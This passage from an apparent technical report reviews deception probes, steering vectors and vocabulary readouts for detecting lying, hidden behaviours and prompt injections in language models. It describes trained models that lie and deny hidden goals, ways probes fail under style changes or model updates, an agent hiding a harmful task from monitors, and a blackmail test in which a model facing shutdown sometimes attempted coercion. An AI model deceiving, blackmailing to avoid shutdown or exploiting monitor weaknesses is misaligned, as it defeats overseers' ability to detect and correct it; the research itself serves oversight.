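However, inserted behaviour isn't always easy to detect. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One type believed the user was female. It used feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but claimed not to know the user's gender when asked. The researchers kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

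Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5. Apollo's type of probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on base models prompted to lie about trivia, but only 0.52 on the trained models. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the scores still contained some information about lying, but the threshold was in the wrong place to use it.

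To test whether the training had made the lies harder to detect, Cooney and colleagues used prompts to produce the same gender-hiding behaviour in models without the training. Apollo's type of probe was near chance there too, so it detected this kind of lie poorly whether the behaviour came from training or prompting. They also built a probe that reads the model's yes-or-no answer to "did you lie?". Its balanced accuracy was 0.85 on the prompted version but had a median of 0.65 across all the trained models, so the training probably did make detection harder for this probe.

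Sleeper agents may therefore be easy to detect because their trigger is sharp, and not because deliberately inserted behaviours are easy to detect in general. There is still no comparable test on a model that learned to deceive without deliberate training.

### Detection and steering in AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared discriminants with other methods on a much wider range of concepts. It tested 500 concepts at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 144 training examples, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the half that contained the concept.

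The benchmark also measured steering, which means changing a model's output to include the concept. A language model gave each response three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction, and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any of them is low. The table gives averages over both models and all layers tested.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
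|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe (logistic regression) | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen using labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Vector trained only to steer | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Principal component of paired differences | 0.712 | 0.127 |
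| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Principal component of positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| LoReFT, which fine-tunes activations | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large set of directions without labels. Two further detectors, based on gradients, scored below 0.5.

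The difference of means, the linear probe and ReFT-r1 were the best detectors, and their scores did not differ significantly. But the difference of means steered more than twice as well as the linear probe. This fits the earlier two-dimensional example, where the direction that best separated two classes was not the direction between their averages. A vector's detection score is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will work as a bias vector.

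Prompting was the best steering method on average, and its lead was much greater on the larger model. For steering, prompting meant adding an instruction written by another language model, and for detection, asking a language model whether the text contained the concept.

AxBench is weaker evidence about behaviours such as lying. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their concept list leans towards individual tokens and misses more abstract ideas. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, so detecting most of these concepts hardly required activations.

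### Topic and wording

As the success of word counts suggests, a probe can detect the topic or wording of a text instead of the behaviour. This is a common confound. *Rift* (2026) trained probes on a small Qwen model's lies about one subject (geography, science or history) and tested them on the other two. Every AUROC was 1.000, but the lies in all three subjects shared a template, and the paper notes that the probes may have learned to recognise it.

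One control is to run a text-only classifier on the same examples. If it does as well as the probe, the test can't show that the activations added anything. Another control is to include hard negatives, which resemble the positive examples but lack the behaviour. AxBench did this with words that have several meanings. For a concept about river banks, a hard negative might be a text about a bank that lends money.

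Changing the style of the text is a harder test for probes. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on Gemma 3 models and then had the models answer in eight styles, including pirate, Shakespearean and sarcastic. The probes for the 27-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 1.000 on ordinary text but fell to chance when the style changed.

Adding four of the styles to the training data raised the average AUROC on the other four to 0.983. The activations therefore already contained the information, but the original direction did not capture it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) collects several other such cases. A probe's failure is much stronger evidence that the probe is inadequate than that the model lacks a linear representation of the behaviour.

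### Labels that mark instructions

Many datasets label a response deceptive because the researcher told the model to lie. In Kumar's main dataset, the model answered correctly in 29–41% of these cases. The probe for the 27-billion-parameter model scored 1.000 on the actual lies and 0.998 on the correct answers mislabelled as lies. The probe was detecting something about the instruction, whether or not the model had obeyed it.

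Natarajan and colleagues found that the wording of the instruction also strongly affects how well a probe performs. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, facts, layers and token positions. The choice of instruction accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer. They conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive. Kumar's results fit that explanation, but they fit equally well if the probes are simply recognising the instruction.

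Calling a model's false statement a lie requires an assumption about what the model believes. Smith and colleagues point out that a model told to play a dishonest character may only be following instructions, and that some prompts seem to change a model's beliefs. A model that comes to believe a false claim in its prompt isn't lying when it repeats the claim.

A good control keeps the prompt the same and lets the behaviour vary. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) first asked models multiple-choice questions without pressure and kept the questions that a model answered the same way all ten times. They then added a hint that pushed the model towards another answer. They ran each hinted prompt up to 16 times and got some replies that followed the hint and some that didn't. A probe can't separate these just by recognising the prompt.

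### Choosing the best result

When a researcher tries many layers, luck accounts for part of the best test score. On a test set of 50 lies and 50 honest answers, a useless probe's AUROC averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. If someone tried 80 unrelated useless probes, the best would score about 0.64 on average. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the effect is smaller when comparing layers, but it doesn't disappear.

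The solution is to choose the layer, the instruction and the threshold on separate validation data. Natarajan and colleagues show how much this can matter. Their baseline probe had an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets. Choosing one new instruction on validation data raised it to 0.721, while choosing the best instruction for each dataset after seeing the results raised it to 0.797, which they describe as a ceiling. Some of the extra gain probably comes from matching the probe to the type of deception, since their experiments on synthetic data suggest that this helps when the type is known in advance.

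Validation data that closely resembles the test data can still give an overly optimistic result. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes for Google's language model in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They used harmless prompts unrelated to coding for validation and harmless coding prompts for testing. They trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the best validation result. Another version often did much better on the test data, but choosing it for that reason would have defeated the purpose of the test.

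### Rare behaviours and false alarms

Most tests contain a similar number of positive and negative cases, but the behaviour may be rare in real use. Suppose a model writes 100,000 responses, of which 100 are deceptive. A detector catches 95% of the deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones.

The detector catches 95 deceptive responses and raises 999 false alarms, so only 8.7% of its alarms are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of honest and deceptive responses, 99% of them would be. Its AUROC would be the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is.

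In general, the share of alarms that are correct, called precision, is

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the fraction of cases with the behaviour, r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate. Using the corrected recall of 73.2% for Apollo's probe only lowers the precision from 8.7% to 6.8%. The false-alarm rate matters much more. For half of the alarms to be correct, it would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%, and measuring a rate that low takes thousands of honest responses.

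Wu and colleagues tested detection of rare concepts by adding 3,600 negative examples for each concept, so that about 1% of examples were positive. For the difference of means at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) fell from 0.918 to 0.711. They chose the threshold that gave the best F1, so a threshold fixed in advance might do worse.

Low precision is less of a problem if an alarm only triggers a second check. The 1,094 alarms in the example cover about 1.1% of the responses, so a slower, more accurate monitor could examine all of them. Kramár and colleagues used a similar arrangement to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They sent Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain, and this gave a lower error than using Flash for every prompt, although the uncertainty in this comparison was large.

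The false-alarm rate also depends on what counts as one case. A detector that scores each step of a 50-step task, with a 1% false-alarm rate per step, will raise at least one alarm on about 40% of honest tasks if the errors are independent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) argues for checking such choices before treating a good test score as evidence of a useful alarm.

### Long prompts and updated models

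A detector can also fail because its inputs change after testing. Kramár and colleagues trained linear probes on short prompts and averaged the scores over all tokens. The probe missed 13.69% of short requests for help with cyberattacks but 99.13% of those hidden in long prompts, which could contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. A 100-token request in a 900,000-token prompt contributes one part in 9,000 to the average.

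Taking the maximum of a moving average reduced misses on long prompts to 1.73%, but it raised false alarms on harmless long prompts from 0.5% to 13.55%, because a longer text gives more chances for a high score. A larger, non-linear probe that averaged scores within short windows missed 3.03% and had a false-alarm rate of 1.23%. These probes classify users' requests, but a deception probe that averages over a long response could have the same problem.

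Updating the model can also change the false-alarm rate in a way that the AUROC doesn't show. Suppose the scores of honest responses have a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 2.33, which gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. If an update raises every score by 0.5 and the threshold stays the same, the false-alarm rate rises to 3.4%. The AUROC doesn't change because it depends only on how the scores are ranked.

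*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found this pattern after ordinary model updates. A check based on AUROC missed most of the failures. Estimating the false-alarm rate from a trusted set of harmless prompts caught most of them and doesn't need new examples of the harmful behaviour.

### From one kind of deception to another

Probes trained on one kind of deception often fail on another. Kumar trained a probe on instructed lies about facts and tested it on MASK, a benchmark where pressure leads models to contradict their beliefs. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.147, so the probe usually scored honest responses as more deceptive than lies. Using the layer that worked best for the new dataset didn't generally help.

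Natarajan and colleagues had a similar problem on one part of MASK, where Apollo's default instructions gave an AUROC of 0.374. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised it to 0.697. Probes trained on the same kind of data as the test reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Ying and colleagues saw a reversal in the other direction when they tested a probe on five kinds of factual and moral statements after training it on lies told when the model was expected to lie. Its AUROC was about 0.28.

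Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should decide which kinds of deception worry them most and build a probe for each. Ying and colleagues had already succeeded with the alternative, training one probe on as many kinds as possible.

### Larger datasets and current models

Hollinsworth and colleagues took the second approach much further. Their dataset has 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, and they tested probes on several large open models from 2026. In one of their tests, SHADE-Arena, an agent gets an ordinary task and sometimes also a harmful one that it must hide. After each step, the researchers insert a question about whether the agent did anything it wasn't asked to do, and apply the probe to the activations on the answer.

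The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that monitored the agent's actions. The gap was larger at low false-alarm rates. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe's detection rate for harmful steps was at least 25 percentage points higher than that of a monitor using Kimi K3, another large open model. The thresholds came from the test data, so rates in real use could differ.

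Results improved with more training data and showed no sign of levelling off. Linear probes, averaged over several layers, did nearly as well as more complex probes on most of the larger models. The exception was Kimi K3, where the linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.89 and the best non-linear probes reached 0.98. Simple discriminants therefore remain competitive on some current models, provided the training data is varied enough.

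Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested seven of the hidden behaviours from Cooney and colleagues' study and one of their own. Their most complex probe had an AUROC above 0.9 on five of the eight models. It reached 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that hid the user's gender, and only 0.63 on one that deliberately underperformed at maths. This is a clear improvement on Apollo's type of probe. But simply comparing the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying the lie worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908.

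Hollinsworth and colleagues added a model that favours a fictional cloud provider when advising business customers and denies doing so. It behaves normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. When a free user asked the same question, the model gave the same denial, but the probe flagged only 2% of these responses. They suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when talking to free users. A developer who tested it only as a free user would therefore get a reassuring score, even though the model would still behave harmfully with business customers.

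## What happens when the discriminant is added as a bias vector

To use a discriminant as a bias vector, a researcher runs the model up to a chosen layer and replaces the activation h with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the direction, such as the difference of means, and α is the strength. The remaining layers then continue from h′.

Adding the same vector at every position is equivalent to editing the layer's b₂, because the layer's output becomes

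m + W₂ σ(W₁a + b₁) + (b₂ + αv)

In the largest GPT-2, the edit changes 1,600 of about 1.5 billion parameters. Llama 2's MLPs have no b₂, which is equivalent to a b₂ of zero, so the edit adds a new bias vector.

Many steering methods change only some positions, which a bias parameter can't do.

### Layer, positions and strength

Researchers usually choose a layer by trying several. In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues tried a "weddings" vector at all 48 layers of the largest GPT-2. For each layer, they generated 200 continuations of "I went up to my friend and said" and counted those with a wedding-related word. The vector already worked at the first layer and worked best at layer 6, where over 90% of the continuations had a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without the vector. It became less effective at later layers. Layer 6 is early in the model, but Turner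 and colleagues say that middle layers generally work best, so the best layer probably depends on the vector.

The vector should also come from the layer where the researcher adds it, or one nearby. Braun notes that earlier work found that vectors had much weaker effects when added far from their original layer. This is consistent with the changes of coordinates that cause problems for the logit lens.

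What the experiment tests depends on where the vector is added. A vector added at the end of a statement can influence a later answer only if attention carries its effect forward, while one added where the model gives its answer can act on the output much more directly.

For the difference of means, α = 1 moves the average of one class onto the average of the other. Larger values are common, and Turner and colleagues typically used strengths between 3 and 15 for vectors made from a single pair of prompts. But normalisation limits the useful strengths, and very strong vectors do make a model's writing worse. Suppose h has length 10 and v has length 2 and is at right angles to it. The activation turns by 11 degrees with α = 1 and by 72 degrees with α = 15. At the higher strength, the next layer receives mostly v and little information about the text.

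### A step along each direction

In the earlier two-dimensional example, honest answers averaged (−1, 0), lies averaged (1, 0), and the two numbers had a correlation of 0.8 within each class. A step of length 2 along the difference of means moves the average honest answer to (1, 0), which is the average lie. A step of length 2 along the LDA direction adds (1.56, −1.25), which moves the average honest answer to (0.56, −1.25).

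The LDA step raises the LDA score by 14.2, compared with 11.1 for the other step. However, the LDA step misses the average lie because it also lowers the second number by 1.25. If the model used the second number for something else, such as setting the length of its answer, the step would change that too as a side effect.

A fair comparison between directions also requires a definition of equal strength. Marks and Tegmark scale each direction so that adding it raises its own probe's score by the difference between the two classes' average scores. In the example, this shortens the LDA step to (1.22, −0.98), which has length 1.56.

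### Making a model call false statements true

Marks and Tegmark tested whether their truth directions affect whether LLaMA-2 labels a statement true or false. The prompt gave two labelled examples, such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'. This statement is: TRUE", and a new statement to label. They added the truth direction to the activations at the end of false statements and subtracted it at the end of true ones. The directions came from other kinds of text, including statements about cities, so they had to work on a new topic.

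The score is based on the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". Suppose this difference averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and adding the vector raises the average for false statements to 0.3. The vector has covered 0.9 of a gap of 1.2, so the score is 0.75. A score of 0 means the vector has no effect, and 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones.

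In the table, the first number in each cell is for making false statements "TRUE" and the second is for the reverse.

| Source of the direction | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, difference of means | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
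| "Larger than" | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 1.02 | 0.66 / 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.46 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

The difference of means steered the 13B model much better than logistic regression did, even though the probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. On the 70B model, its advantage was smaller, and logistic regression did better in three of the ten comparisons, all of which tested making the model label true statements "FALSE". The difference of means also steered better than logistic regression on AxBench.

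The scaling rule may account for part of the gap. Under that rule, the length of a logistic regression vector equals the length of the difference of means times the cosine of the angle between them. At an angle of 80 degrees, the logistic regression vector would be 17% as long as the difference of means. Comparing the two at equal length would show how much of the gap comes from direction.

The table shows that adding "smaller than" statements to the "larger than" ones made the probes more accurate on Spanish, but lowered the steering score for the difference of means on the 13B model from 0.71 to 0.26. It is hard to explain why better detection went with worse steering even when the method stayed the same.

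The last row is more troubling. Its direction came from the non-factual passages with likely or unlikely endings, so it had nothing to do with truth, but it still had a large effect with the difference of means. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because true Spanish statements are also much more probable (a correlation of 0.95), but they list it as an open question. The truth directions mostly did better, which is some evidence that they represent more than likelihood, though the experiment can't show that truth accounts for the whole effect.

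### A worst-case argument

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, offers a theoretical reason to prefer the difference of means. Suppose the model acts on a linear score β·h. Adding αv changes the score by αβ·v, so the best direction would be β. But the researcher doesn't know β and has only labelled examples, whose labels might be noisy or describe a slightly different concept from the one the model uses.

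EleutherAI assumes that the model's score, with a suitable constant added, predicts the researcher's labels at least slightly better than a constant guess. It measures prediction error with a loss function that is convex and never increases when a score moves towards the correct label. The usual logistic regression loss meets both conditions.

It follows that β·δ is positive, where δ is the difference of means. Suppose instead that the average score for lies were no higher than for honest answers. Replacing every score with its class average can't increase the expected loss, because the loss is convex. Replacing both class averages with the overall average can't increase it either, because this moves the lies' score up and the honest answers' score down, or leaves them alone. A constant guess would then do at least as well as the model's score, which contradicts the assumption that the score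 does better than any constant guess.

Adding δ therefore moves the model's score the right way for every β that fits the assumption. No other direction is guaranteed to do this. If β is (1, 2) in the two-dimensional example, the step (2, 0) along the difference of means raises the model's score by 2, but the LDA step (1.56, −1.25) lowers it by 0.94.

The argument gives good reason for caution with LDA, but the guarantee is weaker than "worst-case optimal" suggests. It covers only the sign of the change, not its size, because β can be arbitrarily small. It also protects against models that may be unrealistic. A score based on (1, 2) would classify only 64% of the answers correctly, and a model trained on such data would probably not learn to use it when another linear score reaches 95%. If β were the LDA direction, the LDA step would be the better choice.

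The proof also uses the true class averages, which a researcher has to estimate, and it assumes that the model applies the same linear score to every text.

### Activation Addition and Inference-Time Intervention

Researchers controlled text by changing activations before they began using differences of means to do so. Turner and colleagues mention a 2020 method that used a separate classifier to adjust activations during generation, and a 2022 method that found steering vectors by gradient descent. The 2022 method could make a model reproduce a chosen sentence almost perfectly, but it required a separate optimisation for each vector.

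Activation Addition (2023) replaced the optimisation with a subtraction. The researcher picks two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pads the shorter one so that they have the same number of tokens. The model processes both, and the researcher subtracts the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at one layer. The researcher then multiplies the difference by a chosen strength and adds it to the activations for the user's prompt at the same layer. With this vector, GPT-2 continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love.

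Turner and colleagues' method is the difference of means with one example per class, except that longer prompts give a separate vector for each token position. It needs no labelled dataset, and they found most of their prompt pairs within minutes. But they had to search for prompts, layers and strengths that worked, and some pairs failed.

The weddings vectors also show how hard it is to predict the effect of a pair of prompts. The vector from one pair, "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly", made GPT-2 talk about weddings. Both prompts mention weddings, so one might have expected the topic to cancel and leave only the "not".

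Inference-Time Intervention, developed independently by Li and colleagues in the same year, is closer to the discriminants in this report. As Turner and colleagues describe it, the method trains a linear probe on each attention head, using labelled true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. It selects the heads whose probes are most accurate and shifts their activations towards the true answers each time the model generates a token.

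The probes determine where to intervene, but the vector doesn't have to come from them. Marks and Tegmark describe the shift as along the difference of means. A constant added to a head's raw output is still a bias vector, because the attention output matrix maps it to a constant vector in the residual stream.

Inference-Time Intervention needs dozens to hundreds of examples, while Activation Addition can work with two. The extra examples help average out whatever is peculiar to one prompt. Contrastive Activation Addition (2024) keeps the simplicity of Activation Addition but averages the activation differences over many pairs of examples, so its vector is the ordinary difference of means.

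### The offset shared by all activations

Turner and colleagues found that adding the activations for "Love" worked less well alone than when they first subtracted the activations for "Hate". One likely reason is that activations are not centred on zero. In GPT-2 and several other models, the average activation over all kinds of text is a large vector, so any single activation consists largely of this shared average and only partly of information about the particular text.

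Suppose the two-dimensional example had an offset of (10, 10). Honest answers would average (9, 10) and lies (11, 10). Adding the average activation for lies as a bias vector would push activations along (11, 10), which is 42 degrees away from the direction in which the classes differ. Most of the push would be along the offset, which all texts already share. After normalisation, it would also shrink the part of the activation that depends on the text.

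Subtracting the honest average removes the offset and leaves (2, 0). Mean-centring, which subtracts the general average of (10, 10) instead, leaves (1, 0), which has the same direction and half the length. Mean-centring is useful when a behaviour has no obvious opposite, such as writing in Shakespeare's style, because the general average can be computed from a varied set of texts.

The two subtractions don't always give the same direction. If the examples are sports stories, subtracting the general average leaves a mixture of "sports" and "story", while subtracting the average for stories on many subjects leaves mainly "sports". A contrast can also add something unwanted. For example, "Love" minus "Hate" pushes away from hate as well as towards love, and a model may not represent these as opposite ends of one direction.

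The offset also affects readings of a bias vector as words, since without subtraction very different vectors can give the same list.

### Texts that move the wrong way

A vector that works on average can fail on many individual texts. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) measured this for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using a set of two-choice questions for each behaviour. One set tested for short-sightedness by offering the model $10 now or $100 in a week.

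The vector for each behaviour was the difference of means at layer 13, computed from 250 questions, each paired once with the answer that showed the behaviour and once with the other answer. The vector was added with α = 1 and tested on 500 new questions. The measure was the logit of the answer that showed the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer.

Averaged over all behaviours, the vectors increased the logit difference. But for about a third of the questions they reduced it, making the behaviour less likely. This share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50% for the least reliable. A fall in the logit difference doesn't always change the model's answer, so these figures don't mean that a third of the answers flipped.

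The vector helps on some questions and hurts on others, so its effect must depend on the activation it is added to. If the layers after the intervention were linear, adding the same vector would change the logit difference by the same amount for every question. This dependence also undermines EleutherAI's assumption of one fixed β, at least for the less reliable behaviours.

A poorly estimated vector isn't the main problem. In Braun's master's thesis, which extends the same experiments, vectors from 150 questions usually had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with vectors from 500. Braun and colleagues also tried seven prompt formats, some with instructions or worked examples that encouraged the behaviour. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07 across formats, yet no format was clearly better, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one were usually hard to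 steer with the others.

### What predicts reliable steering

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict how well a bias vector will work. The vector is the average of the differences between the activations for each question's two answers. One property is how similar these differences are in direction. When they are similar, the average describes most of them well, but otherwise they partly cancel.

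A researcher can check for cancellation by dividing the average length of the individual differences by the length of their average. The ratio is 1 if the differences all point the same way and higher otherwise. For example, the differences (2, 0) and (0, 2) each have length 2, and their average, (1, 1), has length 1.41, so the ratio is 2/1.41, or about 1.41. In the thesis, the ratio was around 2 for the most steerable behaviours and above 4 for the least steerable.

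The other predictor is how well the two classes separate along the difference of means. Braun measures this as the distance between the class means divided by the typical standard deviation within a class. This ratio is 2 in the two-dimensional example. Behaviours with clearly separated classes were easier to steer, and steering moved the model the wrong way on fewer questions.

These checks take little compute because they use only the training activations. Separation along other directions may be less informative. Braun also projected the activations onto the LDA and logistic regression directions, and even the less steerable behaviours showed little or no overlap. But Braun had fitted the directions to these same activations, and there were fewer activations than dimensions, so overfitting alone could explain the separation. Separation along the LDA direction had no significant correlation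 with separation along the difference of means, although Braun describes the two as correlated in the thesis's discussion section.

Braun concludes that a constant vector is too simple for some behaviours and that these may need a change that depends on the activation. This is plausible, but the evidence is correlational and comes from one fairly old model answering two-choice questions. An earlier study that Braun describes found that the same behaviours tended to be hard to steer in both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat, so the problem isn't unique to one model. It also traced some of the unreliability to the models' preference for particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B", a preference that might matter less in free writing.

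### Tests on 36 models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman et al., 2025) tested three related methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The original papers had each used only a few models.

Two of the methods are meant to replace the examples in a prompt with a vector. A model prompted with five countries and their capitals will usually output the capital of a sixth. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on such prompts. The researcher adds it to the activations for a prompt with no examples, so it is a bias vector. A task vector is the whole activation from a prompt with examples, and the researcher substitutes it for the activation in the new prompt instead of adding it.

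Da Silva and colleagues tested each method on 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation. The table shows the percentage of model and task combinations in which each method recovered a given share of the accuracy the model had with five examples.

| Method | 50% of five-example accuracy | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
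| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they use the best layer for each combination. Searching over settings helped function vectors a lot, which suggests that some of the failures with default settings came from a poor choice of strength or heads. But no default worked in every case. The original method assumes that a few heads carry the task, but in Mistral-7B the vector for capitals had no effect until it used 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, about half of the model's heads.

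The third method, DoLa, uses the logit lens for steering without changing any activations. It compares the final probabilities with the logit lens's probabilities at the earlier layer where the two differ most, and favours tokens whose probability has grown. The idea is that factual knowledge enters in the later layers, so a correct answer should gain more probability than a plausible but wrong one.

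On TruthfulQA, DoLa raised the accuracy of the original Llama 7B from 26% to 32% and that of Pythia-6.9B from 23% to 26%. It made no difference to five of the other eight models and lowered the accuracy of three, with Qwen 2 72B falling from 44% to 39%. Using the logit lens, Da Silva and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers tended to rise sharply at the same layer, so comparing that layer with an earlier one does little to distinguish them.

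None of the three methods adds a difference of means for a behaviour such as honesty, so the results don't measure how well such vectors transfer. But they show that a steering method may work on one or two models and fail on others of similar size and design.

### What a successful shift shows

If adding a vector changes the output in the intended way, the later layers must be responding to that vector. This is causal evidence, which a probe's accuracy can't provide. Turner and colleagues go further and argue that their results show that models use feature-related information to make decisions.

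That conclusion needs more support. In an extreme case, adding the unembedding vector for "TRUE" just before the output step raises the logit of "TRUE" for almost any statement, even in a model that doesn't represent truth. Marks and Tegmark's experiment is more convincing because they intervened at the end of the statement, several tokens before the answer. But their result for likely text shows that a direction can still work because of something that merely correlates with truth.

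One control is to add random vectors of the same length at the same layer and positions. Any large change may disrupt the model, which might then fall back on a default answer. If that default were "TRUE", even a meaningless vector would seem to make the model treat false statements as true. Subtracting the discriminant from the activations for true statements, as Marks and Tegmark also did, helps to rule this out, because a default answer would shift the model's responses in the same direction for true and false statements.

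Another control is to test whether the model keeps its other abilities. Turner and colleagues ran GPT-2 on 29,774 general-knowledge sentences with and without the weddings vector, and how often the right word was among its top predictions barely changed. This suggests that the vector does little damage at a strength of 1, but they say they don't understand when larger strengths cause damage. Braun cites other work in which steering vectors modestly reduced performance on unrelated tasks.

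A vector that passes both controls still may not correspond to anything the model does without it. Adding the vector can produce activations that no ordinary text would, and the later layers may respond to them in ways they do not in normal use. To test whether the model relies on a direction, a researcher can remove it from ordinary activations and see whether the behaviour weakens. If it does not weaken, the model may still use the direction, because it could have another way to produce the same behaviour.

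## What vocabulary readouts reveal about behaviour

A vocabulary readout can point to behaviour that nobody thought to look for, because researchers don't have to choose a behaviour and collect examples of it first, as they do when they test a direction by steering. Researchers have used lenses to find attacks on a model, secrets that its developers trained it to keep, and misconduct that its output doesn't reveal. They also use lenses to work out what a bias vector adds.

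### Prompt injections and secret words

A prompt injection is text that an attacker places in a model's input to override its instructions. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to record how a model's prediction changed from layer to layer, and found that they could use these changes to detect malicious inputs with high accuracy. Nobody had to read the predicted tokens, so the tokens didn't need to make sense, but the method also gave no indication of how the model had interpreted the attack.

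Gurnee and colleagues found a case where the words read out by the Jacobian lens were themselves informative. An auditing agent told Claude Opus 4.5 to search for anything it was curious about, and Opus looked up recent interpretability research. The agent returned fake search results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team. Opus ignored them and reported invented research progress instead.

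Inside the fabricated results, the top words included "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison". This suggests that Opus ignored the results because it had recognised an attack, although the evidence comes from a single transcript. When the user asked whether Opus had seen the results, the top words changed to "transparency", "honest" and "truth".

A readout is easier to check when someone already knows the answer. In 2025, Cywiński and colleagues trained models to hide a word, such as "gold" or "leaf", while giving hints to help the user guess it. They found that interpretability methods, including the logit lens, could recover such words. This task suits a lens because the secret is a single word and the hints depend on it, but most behaviours can't be summed up in one word.

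### The blackmail test

One of Anthropic's safety tests puts a model in charge of a company's email. The model learns from the emails that an executive plans to shut it down that day and is having an affair. Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it read the emails, before it had written anything.

| What Sonnet was reading | Words in the readout |
|---|---|
| Emails about the affair | "leverage", "black" (the start of "blackmail"), "compromise", "scandal" |
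| The end of the incriminating email | "evidence", "confirmed", "leaked" |
| The shutdown announcement | "threat", "survival", "shutdown", "preservation" |
| A timestamp close to the shutdown | "destruction", "death", "shutdown" |
| The last token before its reply | "leverage", "threatening", "murder", "solution" |

Gurnee and colleagues interpret the last row as Sonnet considering coercion. That may be right, but anyone who understood the emails would see the opportunity for blackmail, even if they would never take it. We therefore can't tell from a list of words whether Sonnet intended to blackmail the man or only recognised that someone could.

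"Fake" and "fictional" also appeared early in the prompt, so Sonnet may have behaved well only because it recognised a test. To check, Gurnee and colleagues collected 28 tokens that suggested an artificial situation, such as "fake", "scenario" and "benchmark". They removed the corresponding directions from the middle layers at every position and ran six versions of the test 30 times each.

With the directions removed, Sonnet said it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none of 180 without the removal. If the runs were independent, a split this uneven would happen by chance about once in 10,000. The removed directions therefore affect Sonnet's behaviour, although it still refused in 93% of runs, usually on ethical grounds.

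It is less certain that the directions matter because they represent recognition of a test. Removing 28 directions at every position might disrupt Sonnet's reasoning in other ways and weaken its refusals. One control is to remove the directions for 28 unrelated words, matching the overall size of the change, and check whether blackmail stays at zero.

Another experiment shows how a comparison model can help. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write a short ethical reflection whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for one. They then tested it without asking for reflections. In the test, they gave Haiku transcripts from an agent that had fabricated a software bug and asked it to summarise the agent's progress. The training lowered Haiku's average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1.

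Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 (higher is worse), but left the original model's at 0.25. If the removal made models less honest in general, the original model's score should have risen too. In a second test, which used roleplays with hidden deceptive instructions, the original model's score did rise, from 0.38 to 0.48. The trained model's score rose from 0.05 to 0.23, so part of that increase may be unrelated to what the training added.

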